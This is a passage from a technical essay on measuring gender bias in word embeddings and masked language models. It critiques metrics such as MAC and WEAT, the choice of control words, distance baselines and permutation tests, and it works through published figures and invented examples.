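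If the estimates for female and male terms were independent, the standard error of their sum would be about 0.010 for each list of traits and 0.007 for the verbs. The actual standard errors are 0.004 and 0.002. Pairing raises the result for the first list of traits from 1.8 standard errors, which most researchers would call inconclusive, to 4.5, and the result for the verbs from 2 to 7.

These differences are also tiny. Half the number in the last column corresponds to the gap between the associated and opposite averages, and it is below 0.01 in all three cases. A stereotype can thus show up clearly in a statistical test even when associated and opposite words are, for most purposes, equally far away. Traits and verbs may behave differently from occupations, and these vectors come from a different corpus. But with only 25 occupations and no pairing, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak would have had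 little chance of detecting a difference this small.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) examines masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The researchers hid the gendered word in sentences such as "my father is a cautious person" and calculated how much the trait word changes the probability of the gendered word. Their statistical model estimates the effect of gender while adjusting for each sentence pattern and each trait word, so that differences between trait words do not obscure the comparison of genders.

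They also applied the method to data like those of two earlier studies, using occupations and other nouns in place of traits. The average gender gap barely changed for occupations with a balanced workforce (from 0.40 to 0.41) and for male-dominated ones (from 0.99 to 1.00), and it rose slightly for a list of 104 nouns (from 0.35 to 0.40). It changed more for female-dominated occupations, shrinking from −1.18 to −0.83. Shrestha and colleagues also gave more weight to sentences that the language model found more natural, so the adjustment for words may not have caused that change. In a balanced design, where every word appears equally often with both genders, such an adjustment should mainly affect the uncertainty and leave the average difference unchanged.

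A paired analysis of the 2024 study's data would likewise leave the associated and opposite averages in Reddit close to 0.6, and the occupations would still be far nearer to gendered terms than the control words are. The result therefore supports the cautious wording that the two distances are not "much different", but not the stronger claim that they are the same. A paired analysis might find a small but consistent difference, or that the occupations lean in different directions and largely cancel out. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak have published their data and code, so anyone can check.

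## What the human and neutral comparison words show

In the Reddit embedding, the occupations are about 0.6 from the gendered terms, while the control words are about 0.9 from them. This gap is far larger than any difference between the distances to male and female terms. It could reflect an association between gender and these particular jobs, or only the fact that "nurse" and "manager" are words for people, as "she" and "uncle" are. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how far apart unrelated words usually are and what kind of words the controls are.

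### Why a distance needs a baseline

Word vectors do not point evenly in all directions. If they did, unrelated words would have an average distance of 1. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) averaged all the vectors in each of several embeddings and found that none of the averages was zero. The vectors in an embedding therefore share a common component, which makes any two words more similar than their meanings warrant.

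Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The average dot product of two randomly drawn word vectors is the squared length of the mean vector. Dividing this by the square of the average vector length gives approximately the average cosine similarity.

| Embedding | Average length of a word vector | Length of the mean vector | Estimated similarity of random words | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
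| Google News | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| GloVe, web pages | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Continuous bag-of-words, Wikipedia | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Although the two Wikipedia embeddings were trained on the same corpus, a distance of 0.71 would be ordinary in one and would suggest related meaning in the other.

In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson trace the effect to the random words used in training. Early on, the pushes away from several random words outweigh the pull toward one real neighbour, so the word vectors drift to one side and the context vectors to the other. In their experiments, raising the number of random words per real one from 1 to 15 made the word vectors bunch together more tightly.

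The problem can be worse in newer language models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If any two random words had a similarity of 0.99, the word would be less similar to itself across sentences than to other words. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of randomly sampled words before interpreting the result.

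### MAC and its ideal value of 1

Manzini and colleagues used no control words when they introduced the MAC score. They compared it with 1. For a gendered term t and a list A of stereotype attributes, let S(t, A) be the average cosine distance between t and the words in A. Then

MAC = (1 / (number of terms × number of lists)) × Σ S(t, A)

where the sum runs over every combination of a term and a list. For gender, 14 terms and two lists of occupations give 28 averages. Because there are seven terms of each gender, these reduce to four:

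MAC = (D(male terms, male list) + D(male terms, female list) + D(female terms, male list) + D(female terms, female list)) / 4

Here D is the average distance between a group of terms and a list. The first and last distances are for associated attributes, and the middle two are for opposite attributes. All four have the same sign and weight, so the gender difference cancels out and MAC is 1 minus the average overall closeness of the occupations, with each list weighted equally.

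Averaging a word's distances to male and female terms can badly misjudge its gender bias, as two invented occupations show. The first has a similarity of 0.4 to both male and female terms, so its average distance is 0.6, which counts as bias although the word leans toward neither gender. The second has a similarity of 0.3 to male terms and −0.3 to female terms. Its average distance is 1, the ideal value, even though the two similarities differ by 0.6, which is a very large gender difference.

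Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, proved that MAC can miss real bias in this way, and warned that it can also report bias merely because the vectors lie close together in general. They "strongly argue against using the MAC score at all". They also tested MAC on 330 versions of the language model BERT, which they trained on sentences linking 258 gender-neutral occupations to "he" or "she" with probabilities they had set. The gender difference of an occupation tracked its assigned probability moderately well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.4. MAC's average R² was about 0. The flaw is in MAC's formula, so it applies to fixed tables of word vectors as well as to BERT.

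Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that lists without any bias may have a MAC below the ideal value of 1, and that words about human activities may be systematically closer to words for human groups. They doubt that the religion word lists, with a MAC of 0.859, show any bias to begin with. The corresponding similarity, 0.141, is not much higher than the 0.11 estimated for random words in Google News, although the baseline in Reddit may differ. A score of 1 is also not desirable in itself, since replacing all the vectors with random numbers would bring MAC close to 1 but make the embedding useless.

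The gender score of 0.623 is harder to dismiss because it is below all four estimated baselines in the table above, and well below the 0.9 for neutral words in the same embedding. The occupations really are close to the gendered terms, and we need to explain why.

### How many similarities fall inside the band

For gender, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used a cutoff of 0.377, which is 1 − MAC, as the similarity that Manzini and colleagues would have considered a sign of bias. They made the same count for religion and race, where the band around zero is narrower.

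| Reddit embedding | Gender | Religion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 0.623 | 0.859 | 0.892 |
| Band around zero similarity | ±0.377 | ±0.141 | ±0.108 |
| Neutral control words inside | 96% | 56% | 46% |
| Human control words inside | 87% | 55% | 67% |
| Opposite attributes inside | 53% | 43% | 39% |
| Associated attributes inside | 47% | 36% | 33% |

They remark that quite high proportions of even the control words exceed the supposed threshold. This is true for religion, where 44% of the neutral and 45% of the human similarities lie outside the band, but not for gender, where the figures are 4% and 13%.

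Much of this contrast may come from the width of the band. If the neutral words' similarities to gendered terms follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.16, about 96% of them lie within ±0.377, as in the table. But only about 54% lie within ±0.141, nearly the figure for religion. The neutral words' similarities could therefore be distributed in much the same way in both cases.

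The figures for the occupations are also less informative than they look. The edge of the gender band, 0.377, is the average similarity between gendered terms and occupations. About half the values in any roughly symmetrical distribution are below the average, and few similarities are likely to be below −0.377, so about half of the occupations' similarities would fall inside the band in almost any embedding. The contrast with the controls is still informative, however.

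### What the control lists contain

All 25 occupation words are nouns that name a person. Only about eight of the roughly 85 human control words in the article's appendix name people: "visitor", "visitors", "blogger", "character", "candidate", "adults", "everyone" and "anyone". Most of the rest are verbs ("wear", "throw", "eat") or words for meals ("breakfast", "supper"), body parts ("eye", "nose", "leg") and objects or places ("tissue", "door", "cinema"). Some, such as "storage" and "whilst", have no special connection with human life.

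The neutral list is longer, with about 225 words, and even more mixed. "Hydroxide", "velociraptor" and "gouda" are unlikely to have much to do with gender. But the list also contains first names ("billy", "allie", "donovan", "maia") and words for people ("apprentices", "examiner", "marshals"). It also includes "solider", which on Reddit is probably often a misspelling of "soldier", one of the occupations on the male list. These words should slightly lower the neutral list's average distance to the gendered terms. If 15 of the 225 words were at a distance of 0.6 and the others at 0.9, the average would be 0.88 instead of 0.9.

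More seriously, the occupations differ from both control lists in word class and in the kind of thing they name. "Nurse", "manager" and "uncle" all fit into "my ___ told me" or "the ___ was tired", and so do "neighbour" and "stranger". "Breakfast" fits neither sentence comfortably, and "wear" is a verb. An embedding learns from such contexts, so it would place "nurse" near "uncle" even if its corpus contained no stereotypes about nurses. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 may therefore show only that words for people are close to each other.

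The study's own data give some support to this explanation. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak plotted the words around "priest", from the religion list, and found that human control words were nearer than any of the religious stereotypes. The nearest were "blogger" and "candidate", two of the few human control words that name people. The closer of the two was about 0.6 from "priest", the same as the average distance between gendered terms and occupations in this embedding, although no familiar stereotype links priests with blogging.

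The three MAC scores also fit this pattern. For gender, nearly all the terms and attributes name people, and the score is 0.623. For race, most of the attributes also name people, such as "farmer" and "musician", but many of the terms do not, such as "africa" and "china", and the score is 0.892. For religion, some of the terms name people, such as "rabbi" and "imam", but most of the attributes are adjectives such as "greedy" and "hairy", and the score is 0.859. The lists differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

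The flaw also affects the single number that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak suggest, the difference between the average distances to associated attributes and to human words. For Reddit, it would be about 0.3. It would also be about 0.3 if opposite attributes replaced the associated ones, so it would mostly measure how much closer occupations are to gendered terms than words such as "breakfast" are.

### What better controls would look like

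The most useful control would be a list of occupations without a gender stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 327 occupations, and a researcher could use employment statistics or human ratings to pick the gender-balanced ones from a list of that size. Picking occupations because the embedding places them equally close to male and female words would be circular.

General words for people, such as "individual", would make a second control, separating the effect of naming a person from anything specific to jobs. Bailey and colleagues compiled 30 such words and found that they were closer to words for men than to words for women, a result their title summarizes as "people = men". General words for people therefore can't be assumed to be equally close to both genders, but they can still show how close words for people usually are to gendered terms overall.

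All the controls should be singular nouns, like the occupations, and about as frequent as the occupations. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that the average similarity of random words depends on their frequency. Frequency might also explain why the human control words in GloVe are as near to the gendered terms as the occupations are, since many of these control words are very common.

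The table shows some possible results with invented average distances. In every row, the existing human and neutral control words stay at 0.90.

| Associated | Opposite | Balanced occupations | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The gap comes from being an occupation, not from being a stereotyped one |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Stereotyped occupations are unusually close to terms of both genders |
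| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Stereotyped occupations are farther from gendered terms than other occupations are |
| 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Stereotyped occupations are nearer to their own gender's terms and farther from the other's |

If the result were the one in the first row, general words for people would help to interpret it. A distance of 0.60 between these words and gendered terms would suggest that any word for a person is this close to gendered terms. A distance of 0.75 would suggest that something about jobs brings job words closer.

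The second row would be the most interesting because it might mean that people mention gender or family more often when they write about stereotyped jobs, for example by specifying "male nurse". That would link these jobs to gender, but it would not be the expected stereotype, which requires the jobs to be closer to one gender's words than to the other's.

Only the last row shows the expected stereotype, and the evidence there is the difference between associated and opposite attributes. That comparison doesn't need a control for overall closeness, because the same occupations appear on both sides. Balanced occupations would still help find the zero point. If "nurse" has a gender difference of −0.05, and balanced occupations average 0.03 because the embedding places jobs in general slightly nearer to male terms, then "nurse" leans female by 0.08 relative to the balanced occupations.

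### Studies with closer controls

Other researchers have used comparisons of this kind, though for different questions. Zhang and colleagues kept occupations separate from personality traits and animal names.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) used two kinds of control to study how a stereotyped word in a prompt affects the gender that a language model predicts. They tested 124 stereotyped concepts and 21 gender-neutral ones from the same categories, such as swimming and a coffee shop. They also compared each prompt with a generic version, such as "Someone shopped at some store" for "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". They measured how much the specific concept changed the log odds of a female word such as "she" against a male one such as "he".

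Neutral concepts moved all four models tested slightly toward female words, by 0.11 to 0.23, when the person in the prompt was only near the concept, as in walking past a coffee shop. When the person engaged with the concept, the shift ranged from −0.07 to 0.48. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their generic phrases do not perfectly match the wording of the concept prompts.

The largest shift was 0.48, in Llama 3.2 3B. Female-associated concepts moved that model toward female words by 1.27, while male-associated concepts moved it toward male words by only 0.24, which makes the female stereotypes seem five times as strong. Measured from the neutral concepts instead, the two shifts are about 0.79 and 0.72. This correction is rough because there are only 21 neutral concepts and one of the six categories has none.

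## Why a small difference in distance can give a large bias score

Associated attributes may be only a few hundredths closer to gendered terms than opposite attributes are. This difference looks negligible next to the 0.3 that separates occupations from control words in Reddit. But the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) can still give a score near its maximum, because it divides the difference by a standard deviation that may be just as small.

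### How WEAT works

WEAT compares two lists of target words, X and Y, with two lists of attribute words, A and B. In one test, X contains mathematics words such as "algebra", Y contains arts words such as "poetry", A contains male terms, and B contains female terms. "Attribute" has a broader meaning here than in "stereotype attribute", because gendered terms can be the targets in one test and the attributes in another.

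The association of a single target word w is

s(w) = (average cosine similarity of w to A) − (average cosine similarity of w to B)

If A and B are male and female terms, this is the word's gender difference, averaged over the lists. The test statistic and the effect size both compare the associations of the two target lists:

test statistic = (sum of s over X) − (sum of s over Y)

effect size = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

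Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give an example with "he" and "man" in X, "she" and "woman" in Y, "boss" and "architect" in A, and "nurse" and "receptionist" in B. "He" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the words in A and 0.2 and 0.1 to those in B, so its association is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The associations of "man", "woman" and "she" are 0.3, −0.6 and −0.3. The average association is 0.4 for X and −0.45 for Y, a difference of 0.85. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four associations, 0.44, gives an effect size of about 1.9.

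The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often the test statistic is larger than the original. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write in one place that the test permutes the attribute words, but their formula permutes the target words instead.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that the effect size lies between −2 and 2 when the target lists are equally long. It reaches a limit only if all the words in X have the same association and all the words in Y share a different one. If we label the words in X +1 and those in Y −1, the effect size is exactly twice the correlation between the labels and the associations, and a correlation must lie between −1 and 1.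 The score therefore measures how cleanly the two lists' associations separate, so it can be large even when the associations differ very little.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the effect size Cohen's d, for which psychologists conventionally treat 0.8 as large. But Cohen's d usually divides by the standard deviation within the groups and has no upper limit, whereas WEAT's standard deviation also includes the difference between the groups, which limits the score. A WEAT score of 1.81 would be about 4.3 on the usual scale. WEAT's "subjects" are also words rather than people. In a test of careers and family, the effect size was 0.72 for 38,797 people and 1.81 for an embedding, but this doesn't make the embedding two and a half times as biased as the people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rule out such direct comparisons.

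### The same gap on two scales

Let m(X, A) be the average similarity between the words in X and those in A, and likewise for the other pairs of lists. The numerator of the effect size is then

m(X, A) − m(X, B) − m(Y, A) + m(Y, B)

If the stereotype links X with A and Y with B, then m(X, A) and m(Y, B) are averages for associated pairs, and m(X, B) and m(Y, A) are averages for opposite pairs. With lists of equal size, the average over all associated pairs is half of m(X, A) + m(Y, B), and the average over all opposite pairs is half of m(X, B) + m(Y, A). The first average minus the second, which this section calls the gap, is half of WEAT's numerator. The gap is also how much smaller the average cosine distance is for associated pairs than for opposite pairs.

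WEAT and the comparison of associated and opposite distances therefore measure the same quantity, but they scale it and report its uncertainty differently. The 2024 study uses 12 male and 13 female occupations, which only changes the weights from one half each to 0.48 and 0.52.

*Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page in the documentation of the software toolkit Responsibly, describes the same numerator geometrically. When all the word vectors have length 1, the numerator is the dot product of two vectors, one from the average of Y to the average of X and the other from the average of B to the average of A. In the test of mathematics and the arts, the second vector is a gender direction. Swapping the targets and attributes leaves the numerator unchanged but generally changes the effect size, because the standard deviation is then taken over different words.

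*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) repeated the ten tests of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues on the same GloVe vectors and published the average similarities behind each score. The table shows the three tests that concern gender, with gaps calculated from the published averages.

| Test | Associated pairs | Opposite pairs | Gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | male–career 0.18, female–family 0.23 | male–family 0.16, female–career 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.81 |
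| Science and arts, male and female terms | science–male 0.15, arts–female 0.22 | science–female 0.11, arts–male 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | maths–male 0.10, arts–female 0.24 | maths–female 0.09, arts–male 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.05 |

The largest gap is eight times the smallest, but the largest score is only 1.7 times the smallest. For careers and family, the numerator is 0.16 and the standard deviation must be about 0.09. For mathematics and the arts, the numerator is 0.02 and the standard deviation about 0.02. The averages have only two decimals, so the true value of the last gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

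In the mathematics test, the average distance is 0.83 for associated pairs and 0.84 for opposite pairs. Individual similarities have a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09, so the two sets of distances overlap almost completely. WEAT still gives a score above 1 because it first subtracts each word's similarity to female terms from its similarity to male terms. Arts words are closer than mathematical words to both genders' terms by about 0.14, and the subtraction removes this difference. The resulting gender differences vary so little from word to word that a gap of 0.02 between the averages for mathematical and arts words is large by comparison. WEAT thus pairs the measurements for each target word, which the Bayesian model in the 2024 study does not do for occupations.

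### Three levels of detail

The first level of the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) is the ordinary WEAT effect size. The second level is a separate effect size for each target list, which shows, for example, whether male names are closer to career words than to family words, without comparing them to female names. The third level is the four average similarities and their standard deviations.

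For the second level, a program calculates each attribute word's average similarity to the words in a single target list. It subtracts the average for B from the average for A and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the similarities across all the attribute words. Here the permutation test does reshuffle the attribute words.

In the career test, female names lean significantly toward family (−1.39), while male names lean only slightly, and not significantly, toward career (0.31). Female names contribute 0.14 of the numerator of 0.16. In the science test, scientific words lean toward male terms (0.83) and arts words hardly lean (−0.05). In the mathematics test, neither list leans significantly (0.38 and −0.33).

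A WEAT score can be large even when both groups lean toward the same set of words. Wolfe and colleagues found that each group leaned toward its own stereotype in only two of the ten tests, those comparing flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, and in none of the tests of social bias. With young and old people's names, both lists leaned toward pleasant words, the young names more strongly, and the WEAT score was still 1.21.

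Wolfe and colleagues also ran the mathematics test on embeddings of books from each decade between the 1810s and the 1990s. The WEAT score fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. At the second level, arts words leaned significantly toward female terms in most decades before the 1940s, but neither list had a significant lean after that. The high score in the 1990s is therefore a different result from a similar score a century earlier, even though the rise looks like the return of an old stereotype. The later leans may not have been zero, since a test with eight words for each gender can easily miss a small one.

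### What else moves the score

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examined the extreme case of one word in each target list. The effect size divides the difference between the two words' scores by their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the difference, so the result is always 2 or −2. They compared "dog" with "cat", using "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, and got the maximum score from a test statistic of 0.001. They could also reverse a result by choosing other attributes. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man".

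Ethayarajh and colleagues describe these associations as highly significant, with p-values of 0. But two words can be divided between two lists in only two ways, so a p-value of 0 means only that the other division did not give a larger result. If the original division is also counted, as it is in many permutation tests, the p-value can't be below 0.5. Their example is a good argument against using the effect size to measure magnitude, but a weaker argument against tests with longer lists. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight words in each list.

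With more words, the spread within each list also affects the score. Suppose two male-stereotyped occupations each have an association of 0.05 and two female-stereotyped ones each have −0.05. The numerator is 0.10 and the effect size is 2. If one occupation in each list becomes more stereotyped, with associations of 0.20 and −0.20, the numerator rises to 0.25 but the effect size falls to 1.7.

In their earlier paper, Schröder and colleagues illustrated this with vectors from the language model BERT. The score was 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist", and fell to almost zero when they substituted the more stereotyped words "lawmaker" and "nurse". The principle is sound, but these figures can't be right. More stereotyped words increase the score's numerator, and with two words in each list, the score can't fall below 1 if both male-stereotyped words have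 higher associations than both female-stereotyped ones.

Word frequency can distort the numerator itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if its co-occurrence with "male" and with "female" is interchangeable in the data that the embedding summarises. Under idealised conditions, such a word's vector has the same dot product with the vectors for "male" and "female". But cosine similarity divides by vector length, and more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. If both dot products are 1.2 and the word's own vector has length 1, its similarity is 0.40 to a gendered term whose vector has length 3, and 0.30 to one whose vector has length 4. Frequency can distort plain cosine distances in the same way.

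Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most corpora. But even a small imbalance could matter when the gap is tiny. An imbalance that raised all similarities to female terms by 5% would add about 0.007 to the numerator in the mathematics test, a third of the total, because arts words are already closer to gendered terms. Schröder and colleagues reply that many applications compare words by cosine similarity, so a bias in the cosines is worth measuring whatever its origin. This is a fair defence of the measure, but researchers still can't treat the result as a record of what people wrote.

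### Does averaging first create false confidence?

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that WEAT tests averages as if they were raw data, and they object to this for two reasons. First, an average doesn't show how much data went into it. For example, 10 out of 20 and 2 out of 4 are both one half, but the first is better evidence. Second, averages vary less than single measurements, so dividing an effect by their standard deviation makes it look large.

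They support the objection with a simulation of 16 target words in two groups of eight. Each word has eight similarities to A and eight to B, all drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the simulated data have no underlying bias. From one such sample, they picked a division of the words with a test statistic of 0.39, an effect size of 1.27 and a permutation-test p-value of 0.0086. They then simulated 10,000 new samples and reported that about 38% of them had an effect size at least as extreme. If that figure is right, an effect size of 1.27 would be almost no evidence of bias.

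A direct calculation gives less than 1% for the set-up they describe. Each association is the difference between two averages of eight numbers, so its standard deviation is 0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.04. The 16 associations are independent draws from one normal distribution. Since the effect size is twice a correlation, the usual test for a correlation applies:

r = 1.27 / 2 = 0.635

t = r × √(16 − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.635 × 3.742 / 0.773 = 3.08

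With 14 degrees of freedom, the probability of a t at least this far from zero in either direction is 0.8%. It is 0.6% if the program divides by 15 instead of 16 when computing the standard deviation. Both are close to the permutation test's 0.86%.

The study's other figures also contradict the 38%. In the same 10,000 samples, a test statistic as extreme as 0.39 occurred only 1% of the time. The effect size is the test statistic divided by 8 and by the standard deviation of the associations, which is always close to 0.04 in this simulation. The two measures are therefore nearly proportional, so corresponding values must be about equally common. The chart of simulated effect sizes also has an axis that runs to 5, although no effect size can exceed 2. The program must have computed something other than the effect size as defined.

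The formula also closely matches a published p-value. The mathematics test has eight words in each target list, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.06. From these numbers, the formula gives a one-sided p-value of 0.017. The published value is 0.018, according to Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak.

The probability does depend heavily on the number of target words, as the same calculation shows:

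| Target words in each list | Chance of an effect size of 1.27 or more, in either direction, without bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.8% |

With two words in each list, the figure would be about 38%. So at least the p-value still depends on the number of words, even though WEAT averages first.

Any valid test gives a p-value below 0.01 in about 1% of samples without bias, so it is also not a fault that the permutation test gave a low p-value to one such sample. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak say that they picked "a rather unusual one", and about 110 of the 12,870 divisions are at least as extreme.

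The paper also reports ordinary t-tests on the individual similarities. The difference between the two groups of words had a p-value of 0.02 for the A attributes and 0.22 for the B attributes. These results seem much weaker than the WEAT result because each test uses only half the data. The two differences have opposite signs, at about 2.3 and −1.2 standard errors, so subtracting one from the other, as WEAT does, gives (2.3 + 1.2) / √2, or 2.5 standard errors. The corresponding p-value is about 0.01, which agrees with the result from the averages.

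The second reason does hold for the size of the score. Averaging over more attribute words reduces the noise in each association, so the standard deviation shrinks and the effect size grows even if the gap stays the same. With the same noise as in the simulation and a true gap of 0.02, the expected score is roughly as follows.

| Attribute words in each list | Gap | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|
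| 2 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| 128 | 0.02 | 1.79 |

Longer lists make the gap easier to detect without making it larger. A reader who takes the rise from 0.49 to 1.79 as a rise in bias makes the mistake that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe. In their own sample, too, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a gap of only 0.024.

### Fixed and sampled attribute words

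The simulation draws every similarity independently, so it leaves out a more serious source of uncertainty, the peculiarities of individual attribute words. In a real embedding, a word such as "hers" may be unusually far from all the mathematical words.

Let m be the number of words in each target list and n the number in each attribute list. If the peculiarities of different words are independent, the variance of WEAT's numerator is

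V = 2P/m + 2Q/n + 4E/(mn)

P is the variance, within a target list, of how much more similar the words are to A than to B. Q is the variance, within an attribute list, of how much more similar the words are to X than to Y. E is the variance of the remaining noise in single similarities. In the simulation, P and Q are zero, so only the last term is left and averaging does no harm.

The permutation test accounts for the first and last terms but not the second, because every division of the target words uses the same attribute words. Suppose P, Q and E correspond to standard deviations of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, with eight words in each list. Without the second term, the standard error of the numerator is 0.025, so a numerator of 0.06 is 2.4 standard errors from zero and would pass as significant. With the second term, the standard error is 0.039, so the same numerator is only 1.5 standard errors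 from zero and would not pass.

Whether to include Q depends on the research question. A researcher who cares only about "he" and "she" can treat those words as fixed. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues represent careers with eight words, including "executive" and "salary", and family with eight others, including "wedding" and "cousins". Someone else could reasonably have chosen "promotion" and "childcare". A researcher making a claim about careers and family in general has to allow for that choice.

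Psychologists have long faced the same problem with the words and pictures they show to participants. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) cites work on it from as early as 1964. If researchers want their findings to extend to other stimuli, their statistical model must treat the stimuli as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger set. This applies even if they didn't draw the sample at random, as long as they could have chosen other stimuli.

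A simple first check for WEAT is to swap the targets and attributes. This leaves the numerator unchanged, but the permutation test then reshuffles the attribute words instead of the target words. The second level of ML-EAT does something similar for one target list at a time. Female names are significantly associated with family words at this level, so the association is unlikely to come from one or two odd family words. Neither check, nor the Bayesian model in the 2024 study, accounts for variation in both target and attribute words at once.

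*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) shows more directly how a word's bias score depends on the gendered terms used. It scores each word with every pair of male and female terms from the WEAT lists, across ten embeddings for each training method, and reports the minimum, median and maximum scores.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the scores gender explains. For the list of 104 nouns, the gender gap was statistically significant, but gender explained only 6% of the variation, so they called the bias small. Their model treats trait words and sentence patterns as random factors. It lets words differ in their average score but assumes the same gender gap for all of them. To generalise the gap to new words, the model would also have to let the gap vary from word to word.

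The word vectors are themselves estimates, and reshuffling the word lists cannot reveal the uncertainty this adds. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure that uncertainty for GloVe. The method holds the context vectors fixed, so each word's vector can be estimated by a regression fitted to the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts. The size of the regression errors shows how precise the estimate is. A researcher can then draw many plausible versions of each vector and recalculate a bias score with each one.

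Vallebueno and colleagues found much more uncertainty for rarer words such as "rigs" than for "she" in vectors trained on American texts from 1900 to 1999. This may matter little for common occupations in a corpus of billions of words, but it could matter for uncommon names. In the GloVe tests that compared European American and African American names, the WEAT scores ranged from 1.28 to 1.49, even though the average similarity of the African American names to pleasant and unpleasant words was always between −0.01 and 0.02. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the corpus contains too little text with these names.

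## How equal averages can conceal a difference between the genders

The equal distances to associated and opposite attributes invite a simple argument:

1. If an embedding has learned a gender stereotype, associated attributes are nearer to the gendered terms than opposite attributes are.
2. If they are nearer, the averages over the word lists show it.
3. The averages are equal.

Therefore the embedding has learned no gender stereotype.

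Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak rely on something like the first two premises, since they expect associated distances to be "systematically lower" if an embedding is biased. They conclude more cautiously that, with word lists this short, "there usually are no strong reasons to claim the presence of systematic bias". Premise 3 is only roughly true, because the published estimates are consistent with a gap of a few hundredths, and premise 1 doesn't account for stereotypes in the similarities among words that do not state gender. Premise 2 can be false even when the measurements are perfect.

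### Leans that cancel out

Let g be an occupation's gender difference, averaged over the male and female terms. The lean in the stereotyped direction is g for an occupation on the male list and −g for one on the female list. The gap between the associated and opposite averages is the average of these leans over all occupations, so it is zero whenever the positive and negative leans add up to zero.

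The table gives an invented example.

| Occupation | List | Distance to male terms | Distance to female terms | g | Lean in the stereotyped direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | female | 0.66 | 0.54 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| artist | female | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| manager | male | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| janitor | male | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

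The associated distances are 0.54, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.64, which average 0.60, and so do the opposite distances. Yet this embedding links nurses with women and managers with men, as the stereotype predicts, and has two other associations that go against the lists. The equal averages correctly show no overall difference across the lists, but every word on them leans toward one gender. A search program that used the embedding to look for nurses would still favour women's pages, and the opposite lean of "artist" would not correct that.

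Averages work well when most of the words lean the same way. In WEAT's test of flowers and insects, which uses pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that the associated words were somewhat nearer in all three embeddings. With occupations, the differences are more likely to cancel out, because the gender of some occupations is debatable. "Artist" and "clerk", for example, are not obviously female.

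One way to prevent cancellation is to ignore the direction of each lean. The direct bias score of Bolukbasi and colleagues does this by averaging the absolute cosines between a list of words and the gender direction:

direct bias = average of |cos(w, gender direction)|^c

The exponent c determines how much small leans count. With c = 1 and g in place of the cosine, the four occupations above score 0.10 instead of zero.

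The drawback of this score is that random leans don't cancel out either, so it is above zero for any list of words. Zhang and colleagues' figures for frequent words in Google News suggest a baseline of about 0.04, if the gender differences follow a bell curve. The score for occupations is about 0.07, so they seem to lean more than ordinary words do, but the score can't show whether they lean in the stereotyped direction.

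### A lean shared by every word

Equal averages can also hide a lean toward one gender that all the occupations share. For example, every occupation could be 0.55 from every male term and 0.65 from every female term.

| | Male terms | Female terms |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations on the male list | 0.55 (associated) | 0.65 (opposite) |
| Occupations on the female list | 0.55 (opposite) | 0.65 (associated) |

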